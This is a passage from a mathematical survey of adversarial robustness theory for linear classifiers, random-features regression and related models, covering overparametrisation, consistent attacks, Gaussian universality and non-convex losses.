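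| Class of weights | Complexity without attack | Attack term |
|---|---|---|
| bounded $\ell_2$ norm | about 3 | 0.010 |
| bounded $\ell_1$ norm | about 12 | 0.008 |

The attack term is smaller for the $\ell_1$ class, so the bound correctly implies that a stronger attack improves $\ell_1$ relative to $\ell_2$. The bound on the error contains twice the complexity, so the difference due to the attack is 0.004, about a tenth of the roughly 0.04 difference between the boundary errors of the two penalties. The terms that remain without an attack are too large to give a useful bound on an error rate, and they favour $\ell_2$ at any realistic budget.

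The attack term is small because an attack subtracts the same amount, $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$, from every training margin, and the random signs in the complexity make these equal contributions nearly cancel. The boundary error comes from fresh inputs near the decision boundary, where this cancellation does not occur. Most of the attack's effect enters the bound through the robust training error, which the bound does not predict.

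Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, had already pointed out that the radius $W$ matters as much as the dimension factor. A teacher with many non-zero weights has an $\ell_1$ norm about $\sqrt d$ times its $\ell_2$ norm, which cancels the apparent advantage of the $\ell_1$ class. Their bounds for $\ell_\infty$ attacks lead to different advice for different data:

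| Teacher weights | Inputs | Penalty the bounds favour under attack |
|---|---|---|
| sparse | dense | $\ell_1$ |
| sparse | sparse | $\ell_1$, increasingly with the budget |
| dense | dense | little difference |
| dense | sparse | $\ell_2$ |

They tested these predictions without an explicit penalty, relying instead on optimisation algorithms that favour weights with a small norm. On robustly separable data, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, which minimises the $\ell_2$ norm under the margin constraints. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest gradient at each step, minimises the $\ell_1$ norm under the same constraints when used with the exponential loss and very small steps. For dense teachers and dense inputs, the two algorithms had similar gaps between training and test accuracy without an attack. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with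 few training examples, the gap was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent. The bound had predicted little difference in this case, which is also the closest to the Gaussian model of Vilucchio and colleagues.

The model's parametrisation can have the same effect as the algorithm. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as a difference of two squares, $w_j=u_j^2-v_j^2$, and ran gradient descent on $u$ and $v$. The set of possible classifiers stays the same, but a small $\ell_2$ norm of $(u,v)$ now corresponds to a small $\ell_1$ norm of $w$. In their simulations, this model also had a much smaller robust gap than a model trained by gradient descent directly on $w$.

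Training without an explicit penalty also combines two norms. The direction that these algorithms find minimises

$$\|w\|_r+\lambda(\varepsilon,n)\,\|w\|_{p^*}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where the algorithm determines $r$ and the coefficient $\lambda(\varepsilon,n)$ grows with the budget. At the largest budget for which the data are still robustly separable, every choice of $r$ gives the same classifier. The algorithm therefore matters most at intermediate budgets, and Tsilivis and colleagues found that the advantage of coordinate descent first grew with the budget and then disappeared.

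## Whether extra parameters make a model easier to attack

In the linear models discussed so far, adding a weight also means adding a feature, so they do not isolate the effect of model size. Results for larger models seem to conflict. Extra parameters make an adversarially trained regression model less robust in one analysis, but reduce a classifier's error under attack in another.

### Regression with random features

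Hassani and Javanmard, in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^N\theta_k\,\phi(\langle a_k,x\rangle),\qquad \phi(t)=\max(0,t)-\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

The $a_k$ are random unit vectors, and training fits only $\theta$. The number of parameters $N$ can therefore grow while the inputs and the teacher stay the same. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the labels come from a linear teacher with $\rho=1$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$. Training uses the squared loss and the same $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ as testing. $N$, $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion.

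The dual-norm formula does not apply directly, because a perturbation could switch units on or off. A perturbation of constant length, however, can change only a small fraction of the $N$ numbers $\langle a_k,x\rangle$ appreciably, so almost no units switch. Near $x$ the network is effectively linear, and the attacker can move its output by $\varepsilon$ times the length of its gradient. Hassani and Javanmard prove that the error of this approximation vanishes as $d$ grows, and that the gradient has nearly the same length $g$ at almost every training input. About half the units are active at any input. To leading order, their expression for $g$ reduces to

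$$g^2=\|b\|_2^2+\tfrac14\|\theta\|_2^2,\qquad b=\tfrac12\sum_k\theta_ka_k .$$

The features are still not Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian $t$, $\phi(t)$ equals $t/2$ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with $t$ and has variance $\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.091$. By the Gaussian equivalence property, replacing the remainders of the $N$ features with independent Gaussian noise does not change the limiting errors. This works because the output sums many small, weakly dependent terms, so a central limit theorem applies to it. Hassani and Javanmard extend earlier proofs of this property to adversarial training, where the loss contains $g$ and the activation has a kink.

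The adversarial risk then has the same form as in linear regression, with $g$ in place of the length of the weights and a standard risk of

$$\Omega^2=\sigma^2+\Bigl\|b-\frac{w_\star}{\sqrt d}\Bigr\|_2^2+0.091\,\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

In the equivalent model, the features and the teacher's score are jointly Gaussian. A linear function of the features predicts part of the score, and the rest acts as additional label noise. The unpredicted part accounts for 45 per cent of the score's variance at $N=d$, 14 per cent at $N=3d$ and 4 per cent at $N=10d$, according to the formula in the theorem. The CGMT now applies and reduces training to a min-max problem over five scalars, as in linear regression. The objective also contains a function that describes the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products $\langle a_k,a_l\rangle$.

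### How robust error changes with width

Without an attack, Hassani and Javanmard find the usual double descent, with a peak at $N=n$ and the lowest error at infinite width. Under attack, with three examples per input dimension and no label noise, the best width is finite for budgets up to 0.5. This width is still larger than $n$, but the adversarial risk rises beyond it. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ with 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, they show cases where the risk increases over the whole plotted range of $N/n$. The peak also moves to larger widths as the attack gets stronger. Simulations at $d=100$ and $n=300$ matched these curves closely.

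For budgets of 1 or more, the trained network does worse at every width than a predictor that always outputs zero. Hassani and Javanmard call this somewhat surprising, but no predictor can do much better than predicting zero in these cases. At $\varepsilon=1$ without label noise, even the best multiple of the true weights has adversarial risk 0.90, compared with 1 for predicting zero. With noise variance 0.5, the best linear predictor improves on predicting zero by less than 0.1 per cent.

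The equivalent Gaussian model also shows what happens at very large widths. Suppose some weights fit every training label exactly. Their average training objective is $\varepsilon^2g^2$, up to a constant factor, because all the residuals are zero. The trained weights do at least as well, so their gradient cannot be longer. If $N>n+d$, one can fit the labels using the noise part of the features alone, with $b=0$, and this gives

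$$g^2\le\frac{(1+\sigma^2)\,n}{(1-2/\pi)(N-n-d)} .$$

With $n=3d$ and no label noise, the bound is 0.32 at $N=10n$ and 0.03 at $N=100n$. The variance of the predictions on fresh inputs is at most $g^2$, so the network ends up predicting zero almost everywhere while still fitting its training labels. At any positive attack budget, its risk tends to $1+\sigma^2$ as $N/n$ grows. Under weak attacks, a moderately wide network has a risk below this limit, so the optimal width is finite.

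The same bound helps reconcile this finding with a well-known argument in favour of large models. Bubeck and coauthors proved that a model must have some minimum steepness to fit noisy data exactly. For inputs of length $\sqrt d$, this minimum is at least of order $\sqrt{n/N}$, so smooth interpolation requires many parameters. The gradient bound falls at the same rate. Wide networks can fit the data smoothly, but a smooth network is of little use if it is smooth because its output does not depend on its input.

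### Fitting noiseless data exactly

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, show that an exact fit can be harmful even when every label is correct. They allow only consistent attacks, which leave the teacher's score unchanged. For a linear teacher, such a perturbation must be orthogonal to $w_\star$.

Their regression model has isotropic Gaussian inputs and $\rho=1$, and it is trained without perturbations. The error of the weights splits into a part along $w_\star$, with squared size $A=(1-m)^2$, and an orthogonal part, $B=q-m^2$. The standard risk is $A+B$. A consistent $\ell_2$ attack can use only the orthogonal part, so the robust risk is

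$$A+(1+\varepsilon^2)B+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{B(A+B)} .$$

When $\alpha=n/d$ is below 1, the shortest vector that fits the data is the projection of $w_\star$ onto the span of the training inputs. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random $n$-dimensional subspace preserves a fraction $\alpha$ of its squared length, so $m=q=\alpha$. The standard risk is therefore $1-\alpha$, and the orthogonal error is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$.

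A small ridge penalty $\lambda$ shrinks this projection slightly. The standard risk changes only by order $\lambda^2$, because the exact fit already has the lowest standard risk of all ridge estimates, while the orthogonal error falls in proportion to $\lambda$. So for every positive attack budget, some positive penalty lowers the robust risk. The table gives values from the asymptotic formulas of Donhauser and colleagues at $\varepsilon=0.4$, with the penalty chosen to minimise the robust risk.

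| $\alpha=n/d$ | Standard risk, exact fit | Robust risk, exact fit | Standard risk, tuned ridge | Robust risk, tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.125 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Predicting zero has a risk of 1, and the exact fit has a higher risk than that at four or more weights per example. Regularisation helps most in this range, but it cannot make up for the missing data. At eight weights per example, the best ridge estimate is almost zero.

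Donhauser and colleagues trained classifiers with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the logistic loss and a ridge penalty, on labels from a teacher that uses a single feature. With 1,000 examples and eight times as many features, some classifiers withstand every allowed attack on the training set. Reducing the penalty well beyond the point where this becomes possible raised both the standard and the robust error. Running gradient descent for too long also raised both errors.

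Ordinary training perturbations might have caused this by acting as label noise, since at a budget of 0.1 they push about 8 per cent of the training inputs across the teacher's boundary. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with consistent perturbations, which do not cross the boundary, and the robust errors were similar. They also used the CGMT to derive the limiting errors for both kinds of training, and these limits predict the same benefit from regularisation.

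The proposed explanation for the classification result is a conjecture supported by simulations. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, where the logistic loss is nearly linear, so training maximises the average margin under attack. With a weak penalty, training maximises the smallest margin instead. In high dimension, this requires raising the margins of all the examples, which spreads the weights over many irrelevant features and makes an $\ell_\infty$ attack more effective.

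In one experiment that fits this account, flipping a moderate share of the training labels lowered the robust error of the unregularised classifier, because no classifier could then fit all the data. A tuned ridge penalty still gave a lower robust error at every noise level.

### Fitting noisy data exactly

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, ask whether a cleverer method could fit noisy data exactly and still be robust. Their results cover every estimator that comes within a tolerance $\eta$ of each training label, whatever its architecture or number of parameters. The true function has smoothness $\beta$, the inputs lie in a cube of fixed dimension $d$, and only $n$ grows. Up to constant factors, the best achievable worst-case risk is

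$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}+\int\mathbb E\max_{i:\,\|x_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\bigl(|\xi_i|-\eta\bigr)_+^2\,dx ,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the noise in the $i$-th label. The first two terms are the best rate for estimators that need not fit the data. The last term is the price of interpolation. An attacker can move a test input onto a nearby training input, where the model has to reproduce a noisy label.

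On average, an attack can reach about $n\varepsilon^d$ training inputs. When this number is small, an exact fit adds a term of the same order to the risk. When it is of order one, the risk no longer tends to zero, and when it is much larger than $\log n$, the risk grows like $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$. More data then makes an exact fit less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. Fitting the data only to within a tolerance of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ is enough to avoid this penalty.

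A one-dimensional simulation with 80 examples compared a local polynomial fit with a method that interpolates the data exactly and is known to have the best possible rate on clean inputs. Under an attack of size 0.05, the median error of the local polynomial fit rose from 0.072 to 0.158, while that of the interpolating method rose from 0.093 to 0.827.

Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. But their mechanism requires an attack that can reach a training input, which is unrealistic in high dimension. The critical radius is of order $n^{-1/d}$, which for 60,000 images of 784 pixels is about 0.99, nearly the full range of a pixel. In the proportional limit, two Gaussian inputs are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so an $\ell_2$ attack of constant size cannot reach one from the other. The harm that Donhauser and colleagues found must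 therefore have another cause, which is that the fitted weights point partly in the wrong direction.

### When a consistent attack exists

The usual robust error also counts attacks that change the correct label. In their paper on consistent attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues consider only perturbations that leave the correct label unchanged, and derive when such a perturbation can change a linear classifier's prediction.

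Since $\langle w_\star,\delta\rangle=0$, one can subtract any multiple of $w_\star$ from the learned weights without changing the attacker's effect on the score:

$$\langle\hat w,\delta\rangle=\langle\hat w-\mu w_\star,\delta\rangle\le\varepsilon\,\|\hat w-\mu w_\star\|_{p^*}\qquad\text{for every }\mu .$$

The best bound uses the $\mu$ that minimises the right side, and convex duality shows that some allowed perturbation attains it. To change the prediction, the attacker has to move the score past zero. Apart from ties, a consistent attack on the input $x$ therefore exists exactly when

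$$\varepsilon\,\min_\mu\|\hat w-\mu w_\star\|_{p^*}\ \ge\ |\langle\hat w,x\rangle| .$$

For an unrestricted attack, $\|\hat w\|_{p^*}$ replaces the minimum. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the minimum is the length of the component of $\hat w$ orthogonal to the teacher. The attacker can then shift the score by at most $\varepsilon\sin\theta$ standard deviations, instead of $\varepsilon$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the learned and teacher weights.

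The consistent boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under a consistent attack. The consistent robust error is the sum of this error and the standard error. Vilucchio and colleagues show that, without label noise, the consistent robust error equals the usual robust error at a smaller attack budget. The reduction factor is the ratio of the two norms.

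In the earlier example with cosine 0.8 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the reach falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the boundary error from 0.240 to 0.136, and the robust error from 0.444 to 0.341. The difference is larger for the teacher's weights, which have a usual robust error of 0.383 and a consistent robust error of zero.

The definition of a consistent attack excludes perturbations that change the teacher's score but not its sign, even though these preserve the label. The consistent error is therefore a lower bound on the error under label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error is an upper bound.

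### The latent-variable model

Vilucchio and colleagues vary the number of parameters by changing $p$, the number of features the learner sees. The label depends on $d$ hidden standard Gaussian variables $z$ through the sign of $\langle w_\star,z\rangle$, with $\rho=1$. If $p\ge d$, the first $d$ features are $\sqrt{p/d}\,z_j+u_j$ and the others are only $u_j$, where the $u_j$ are independent standard Gaussian noise. If $p<d$, the learner sees noisy versions of only $p$ hidden variables. At test time the attacker perturbs $z$, not the observed features.

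Extra parameters here add features that carry no information, but they also make the $d$ informative features more accurate, because the signal variance $p/d$ grows while the noise stays the same.

Let $\gamma=d/p\le1$. This is a version of the block feature model with two groups. A fraction $\gamma$ of the features has variance $1+1/\gamma$, and the rest have variance 1. For $\ell_2$ training with budget $\varepsilon_{\rm tr}$ on the observed features and penalty $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$, the loss side of the self-consistent equations is

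$$\hat m=\alpha\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\mathbb E\bigl[f(+1,\sqrt{q-m^2}\,Z)\bigr],\quad \hat q=\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb E[f^2],\quad \hat V=-\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb E[\partial_\omega f],\quad \hat P=\frac{\alpha\gamma\,\varepsilon_{\rm tr}}{\sqrt P}\,\mathbb E[yf],$$

with the same proximal residual $f$ as in the replica calculation. The two groups have different stiffnesses,

$$D_1=\lambda+\hat P+(1+1/\gamma)\hat V,\qquad D_0=\lambda+\hat P+\hat V .$$

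Writing $L$ for the mean squared weight on the informative features, the other equations are

$$m=\frac{\hat m}{D_1},\qquad L=\frac{\hat m^2+(1+1/\gamma)\hat q}{D_1^2},\qquad P=\gamma L+\frac{(1-\gamma)\hat q}{D_0^2},$$

$$q=L+P,\qquad V=\frac{1+\gamma}{D_1}+\frac{1-\gamma}{D_0}.$$

A consistent $\ell_2$ attack on $z$ has a reach of $\varepsilon\sqrt{(L-m^2)/q}$. Weights on the uninformative features add to $q$ but not to $L$, so they make the score noisier without giving this attacker anything to use. (The theorem as printed gives both groups the stiffness $D_1$ and omits a factor $\sqrt{p/d}$ from $m$. The equations here follow from the definitions.)

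Vilucchio and colleagues solved the problem for $\ell_\infty$ training, tuning the ridge penalty and the training budget together. As $p/n$ increased, the consistent robust error fell, and fell faster with more data. The consistent boundary error and the usual robust error were nearly constant or rose slightly. Simulations at $d=500$ with ten datasets per point supported the curves.

Much of this also happens with a very strong ridge penalty, where the formulas are simple enough to check by hand. The weights are then proportional to $\sum_iy_ix_i$. Up to a common scale, $m^2=2\alpha^2/\pi$, $L-m^2=(1+\gamma)\alpha$ and $q=(1+\gamma)m^2+(1+3\gamma)\alpha$. The errors for $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$ are as follows.

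| $p/d$ | Standard | Consistent boundary | Consistent robust | Usual robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.469 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.123 | 0.443 | 0.489 |
| 8 | 0.265 | 0.138 | 0.403 | 0.472 |
| unlimited | 0.231 | 0.149 | 0.380 | 0.463 |

The consistent robust error falls because the wider model makes fewer mistakes on clean inputs. This also partly explains why the boundary error rises, since there are more correctly classified inputs for an attack to flip.

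### Extreme width and other checks

Vilucchio and colleagues also expand the errors for logistic training as $p/n$ tends to infinity, and conclude that both trends eventually reverse. The consistent robust error would then rise with width, and the consistent boundary error would fall. They suggest that such a reversal may explain conflicting experiments on large networks.

With the missing factor restored in the equation for $m$, $m$ tends to a positive constant and the errors level off. The expansion also omits this factor, so its overlap vanishes like $\sqrt{d/p}$, and the standard error would rise to one half. In the model as defined, the informative features become exact copies of the hidden variables, up to scale, and a very wide classifier still learns from them. Logistic training with a strong ridge penalty gives the classifier in the table, whose standard error tends to 0.231.

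The robust error can still reverse direction, though more mildly. For the same classifier at $\alpha=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the consistent robust error is 0.638 at $p=d$, 0.631 at $p=8d$ and 0.633 in the limit, while the boundary error keeps rising.

The trends at moderate width do not require a linear classifier. Vilucchio and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden units on the same kind of data, with $d=1000$ and between 1,000 and 16,000 observed features. As the number of features grew, the consistent robust error again fell, and the consistent boundary error and usual robust error rose. The hidden layer stayed the same size, so the experiment tests the effect of more input features, not of a wider network.

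To test this on images, they computed 784 random features from pictures of two handwritten digits or two kinds of shoe. They fitted a linear classifier to these features and used it as the teacher. The learner received noisy measurements of the features, as in the latent-variable model. The consistent boundary error rose with $p$, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of examples, so the image data only partly confirm the Gaussian trend.

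### Sources of the disagreement

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of metric. In the tuned latent-variable model, wider models appear slightly more vulnerable when measured by consistent boundary error but less vulnerable when measured by consistent robust error, even though the classifiers are the same. Donhauser and colleagues restricted the attacker to consistent perturbations and still found that exact fits were harmful, so this restriction alone does not make large models look safe.

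The effect of extra parameters also depends on the task, because shrinking all the weights protects a regression model but not a classifier. At large width, the random-features network's predictions shrink so far that its risk approaches that of predicting zero. A rise towards that risk in regression is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier behaves as it gets wider.

Extra parameters can make the same classifier easier or harder to attack, depending on the space in which the attacker operates. In the example with $\alpha=2$, an unrestricted attack of size 0.5 on the hidden variables has a reach of 0.35 standard deviations at $p=d$ and 0.46 at $p=8d$. If the attacker instead perturbs the observed features by the same Euclidean length, the reach falls from 0.35 at $p=d$ to 0.19 at $p=8d$, and tends to zero as $p/d$ grows. This is because the informative features grow in scale, so a perturbation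 of fixed length matters less.

The latent-variable model also omits part of an attack's effect on a real random-features network, because it holds the noise $u$ fixed during the attack. That noise stands for the nonlinear part of the network's features, which changes when the input changes. Hassani and Javanmard include this effect, and it contributes the term $\frac14\|\theta\|_2^2$ to $g^2$. Gaussian equivalence on clean inputs therefore does not guarantee that the two models have the same robust error.

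Tuning probably explains much of the remaining difference. Hassani and Javanmard leave the second-layer weights unpenalised, whereas Vilucchio and colleagues tune both the penalty and the training budget at every width. In the equivalent Gaussian model, a ridge penalty that grows with $N$ can suppress memorisation of the labels while barely affecting the linear part of the fit. With 100 examples per input dimension, for instance, a suitable penalty removes over 90 per cent of the memorisation and shrinks the linear part by about 4 per cent. The infinitely wide network would then behave much like an adversarially trained linear model, and its risk would no longer approach that of predicting zero.

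## What the theorems assume and what happens when an assumption fails

Exact equations for adversarial training exist for eight main cases. The table lists each case with the number of scalars to solve for.

| Work | Data | Loss | Attack | Method of proof | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanmard and colleagues | Gaussian features, linear teacher | squared | $\ell_2$ | CGMT | 5 |
| Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi | two Gaussian clusters | convex, decreasing | $\ell_p$ | CGMT | 7 if separable; 3 if not, for $\ell_2$ |
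| Taheri and colleagues | clusters or teacher labels | convex, decreasing, with ridge | $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ | CGMT | 8 for $\ell_\infty$, 9 for $\ell_2$ |
| Hassani and Javanmard | random features, linear teacher | squared | $\ell_2$ | Gaussian equivalence, then CGMT | 5 |
| Tanner and colleagues | groups of Gaussian features, teacher labels | convex, non-increasing, with ridge | ellipsoid | message passing and Gordon's theorem | 8 |
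| Vilucchio and colleagues, on regularisation | Gaussian features, teacher labels | convex, non-increasing, with $\ell_r$ penalty | $\ell_p$ or ellipsoid | Gordon's theorem | 8 |
| Vilucchio and colleagues, on consistent attacks | hidden Gaussian variables, teacher labels | convex, non-increasing | $\ell_p$ | self-consistent equations | 8 for $\ell_2$ |
| Sabelli | one or two Gaussian classes | squared, logistic and similar | $\ell_2$ | resolvents and stochastic calculus | a few per eigenvector; 2 for isotropic regression |

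The assumptions behind the equations matter more than the number of equations. That number is partly a matter of bookkeeping, since the eight replica equations for a ridge penalty carry the same information as four scalars in the CGMT.

### Gaussian inputs

Gordon's comparison of covariances works only for a Gaussian data matrix, and real features are not Gaussian. The usual defence is universality, meaning that in many training problems, non-Gaussian data with the same means and covariances lead to the same limiting errors.

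*Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2020) proved this for random features without an attack. The proof replaces the training examples with Gaussian ones, one at a time, and bounds how much each swap changes the trained weights. The bound requires a strongly convex objective. *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Saeed and Montanari, 2022) removed that requirement. Its proof transforms the real data matrix $X$ into a Gaussian matrix $G$ along the path $\sin(t)X+\cos(t)G$ and shows that the minimum of the training objective barely changes.

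The theorem's main condition is that the weights $w$ make the score of a fresh input $x$ approximately Gaussian. The score is $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, where $\theta=w/\sqrt d$. For independent features with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, it is enough that $\theta$ has bounded length and that its largest entry tends to zero. Such weights are called delocalised.

Saeed and Montanari use a counterexample to show that the condition can't simply be dropped. Suppose every feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and the loss is zero when the score is exactly $\pm1$. Putting all the weight on one feature then gives zero loss on every example. With Gaussian features and enough examples, no weight vector of length 1 comes close to that.

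The condition applies only to fresh inputs. At the training points, the scores are not Gaussian even when the features are Gaussian, because training moves each score to its proximal value. A central limit theorem alone therefore does not prove universality.

### Universality with a norm in the loss

Vilucchio and colleagues cite universality theorems to support their Gaussian model, but as stated these theorems do not cover the adversarial loss. In Saeed and Montanari's theorem, the loss depends on the weights only through the scores, but an attack makes the loss depend on the dual norm of the weights too. Saeed and Montanari remark that their technique can handle a few extra parameters, but they do not work this out.

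A short argument closes most of the gap for adversarial training. Fix a number $c$ and consider only weights whose shift $\tilde\varepsilon P^{1/p^*}$ is at most $c$. Let $F(c)$ be the minimum, over these weights, of the average of $g(yz-c)$ plus the penalty, where $z$ is the score. The norm now appears only in the constraint, where the theorem allows it, so $F(c)$ has the same limit for both kinds of data.

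The adversarial minimum is the smallest value of $F(c)$ over all $c$, since overstating the shift never lowers the loss. If the loss has slope at most 1, then $F(c+\Delta)\le F(c)+\Delta$. We can therefore approximate the minimum to any required accuracy using a fine grid of values of $c$, so universality at each grid point implies universality of the adversarial training objective.

To derive the errors, Saeed and Montanari then add a small multiple of the test error to the training objective and differentiate the minimum with respect to that multiple. The same method works for $m$, $q$ and $P$ if the limiting minimum is differentiable. Their theorem for binary labels also requires the probability of a $+1$ label to vary smoothly with the teacher's score, so it covers noisy teacher labels but not labels given by the exact sign of the score.

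The trained weights must still be delocalised. Training against an $\ell_\infty$ attack sets many of them to zero, but at a fixed rescaled budget it normally leaves a positive fraction of the $d$ weights non-zero. If one tenth of the weights are non-zero and equal in size, each is 10 per cent of the weight vector's Euclidean norm at $d=1000$ and 0.3 per cent at $d=1{,}000{,}000$. This kind of sparsity is compatible with universality, although the approximation may be rough at moderate dimension.

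Universality can fail if training leaves only a few nonzero weights. This can happen when the teacher uses a single feature, as in the classification experiments of Donhauser and colleagues. Suppose a classifier puts all its weight on one unit-variance feature, and an attacker can move each feature by up to 0.5. The attacker can flip the prediction for 38 per cent of inputs if the feature is Gaussian, but for none if it is always $+1$ or $-1$.

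### When the Gaussian formulas fail

In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) point out that "universality" can mean that the errors match those for Gaussian data, that the score of a fresh input is Gaussian, or that the trained weights are Gaussian. With the squared loss, the errors can match even when the score is far from Gaussian.

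One experiment used a mixture of two losses, $(1-\eta)r^2+\eta|r|$, where $r$ is the residual. The data had 30 independent features with two-peaked distributions and 50 training examples. Gaussian data with the same means and covariances gave the same error as this data at $\eta=0$ but not for $\eta>0$.

This mixture is essentially the loss of adversarial regression. With the score $\langle w,x\rangle$, the cross term in the robust squared loss is $2\varepsilon\|w\|_*|r|$. For a fixed $\|w\|_*$, the loss is therefore a multiple of the mixture with $\eta/(1-\eta)=2\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, plus a constant. Adversarial training therefore lacks the special protection that the squared loss has.

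The adversarial risk contains the mean of $|r|$, so it can depend on the shape of the distribution even for weights trained without an attack. The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ in the risk formula holds for Gaussian residuals. In general, the mean of $|r|$ can be anything up to the root-mean-square residual $\Omega$, so the adversarial risk is at most $(\Omega+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$. In the earlier example, with $\rho=\sigma^2=1$ and a budget of 0.5, the true weights have an adversarial risk of 2.05 if the residuals are Gaussian and 2.25 if they are always $+1$ or $-1$.

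Yaakoubi and colleagues propose a replacement for the Gaussian score:

$$\langle\hat w,x\rangle\ \approx\ \langle\bar w,x\rangle+bZ ,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the trained weights over training sets, $Z$ is a standard Gaussian and $b$ measures how much the weights vary from one training set to another. Only the first term can be non-Gaussian. Their scalar equations keep the Moreau envelope of the loss but average it over the actual distribution of $\langle\bar w,x\rangle$. The derivation relies on a conjectured extension of the CGMT to non-Gaussian data. It also assumes a twice-differentiable loss and penalty, which excludes the hinge loss, the kink in the robust squared loss and $\ell_1$ penalties.

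Clustered data are another exception. If the classes have well-separated centres, the distribution of the score has two peaks, which no single Gaussian can reproduce. The cluster model therefore needs its own equations, although universality may still apply to the noise within each cluster.

### Heavy-tailed inputs

A central limit theorem does not make the score Gaussian when one random factor scales all the features of an input together. Let $x=Sz$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian and $S$ is an independent positive random factor with $\mathbb E[S^2]=1$. Then $x$ has the same covariance as $z$, but its score is a Gaussian multiplied by $S$, whatever the dimension and however evenly the weights are spread.

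For given weights and noiseless labels, $S$ does not change the standard error, because it affects neither the sign of the teacher's score nor the sign of the learner's. It does change the robust error. If $S$ makes the score follow a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to unit variance, an $\ell_2$ attack with budget 0.5 flips 55 per cent of the teacher's own predictions, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 38 per cent. A few inputs with very large $S$ account for much of the variance, so the typical input lies closer to the decision boundary.

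The exact theory survives if one knows the distribution of $S$. After conditioning on the factors, the CGMT applies to the Gaussian part of the data. In the self-consistent equations the envelope at a training point becomes

$$\min_x\Bigl\{\frac{(x-S\omega)^2}{2S^2V}+g(yx-c)\Bigr\},$$

and one also averages over $S$. The number of unknowns does not increase.

Few exact analyses treat heavy-tailed data. In their comparison of methods, Yaakoubi and colleagues mark only three groups of earlier works as allowing a heavy-tailed component. One is the 2024 analysis of robust regression by Adomaityte and colleagues, which covers outliers and heavy tails but not adversarial perturbations at test time.

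### Convexity

The CGMT's upper bound relies on exchanging a minimum and a maximum, which can fail when the loss is non-convex. Gordon's lower bound still holds, but the true minimum could be higher than that bound.

Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, supply the missing upper bound with a message-passing algorithm. They construct the algorithm and its starting point from the solution of a scalar problem in six variables, then show that the algorithm converges to weights whose training objective equals Gordon's lower bound. The starting point contains the teacher weights, so the algorithm serves the proof and is not a training method.

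Convergence requires a stability condition that physicists call the replicon condition. In the notation of the replica calculation with a ridge penalty, it is

$$\alpha V^2\,\mathbb E\bigl[(\partial_\omega f)^2\bigr]<1 ,$$

where $f$ is the proximal residual and $V$ is the response of a weight to a unit force. If the condition holds, small differences between two runs of the algorithm shrink from one step to the next. If it fails, replica symmetry breaks down and the equations give wrong answers.

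Convex losses always satisfy the condition. Their proximal operator never moves two points further apart, so $-V\partial_\omega f$ lies between 0 and 1, and squaring it cannot make it larger. The left side is therefore at most $V\hat V=\hat V/(\lambda+\hat V+\hat P)$, which is below 1 for any positive penalty. In the earlier hinge-loss example, it is about 0.52 without an attack and 0.21 with a training budget of 0.5, so the attack makes the solution more stable.

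The theorem assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the score, which again excludes losses that contain a norm of the weights. For $\ell_2$ attacks, this can be avoided because Vilucchio and colleagues allow the weights to have a prescribed length. On a sphere with $\|w\|_2^2/d=q$, the attack subtracts the constant $\varepsilon\sqrt q$ from every margin, so the theorem applies, and one then minimises over $q$. A full proof would need the limit to hold uniformly in $q$, but the theorem gives it only for each fixed $q$. Other attack norms would need a version of the theorem with a different constraint.

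In a regression model where a fraction of the data are outliers, Vilucchio and colleagues found that the non-convex Tukey loss, which levels off for large residuals, had a lower estimation error than the convex Huber loss after they tuned both. They also studied negative ridge penalties. With such a penalty and a convex loss that grows more slowly than a square, the objective has no global minimum, but it still has a local minimum if the penalty is only mildly negative. In simulations at $d=1000$, gradient descent found this local minimum when it started from small weights and diverged when it started from large ones.

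### A linear score

The worst perturbation has a closed form for a linear score but generally not for a network, because the best direction of attack on a network changes from one input to the next.

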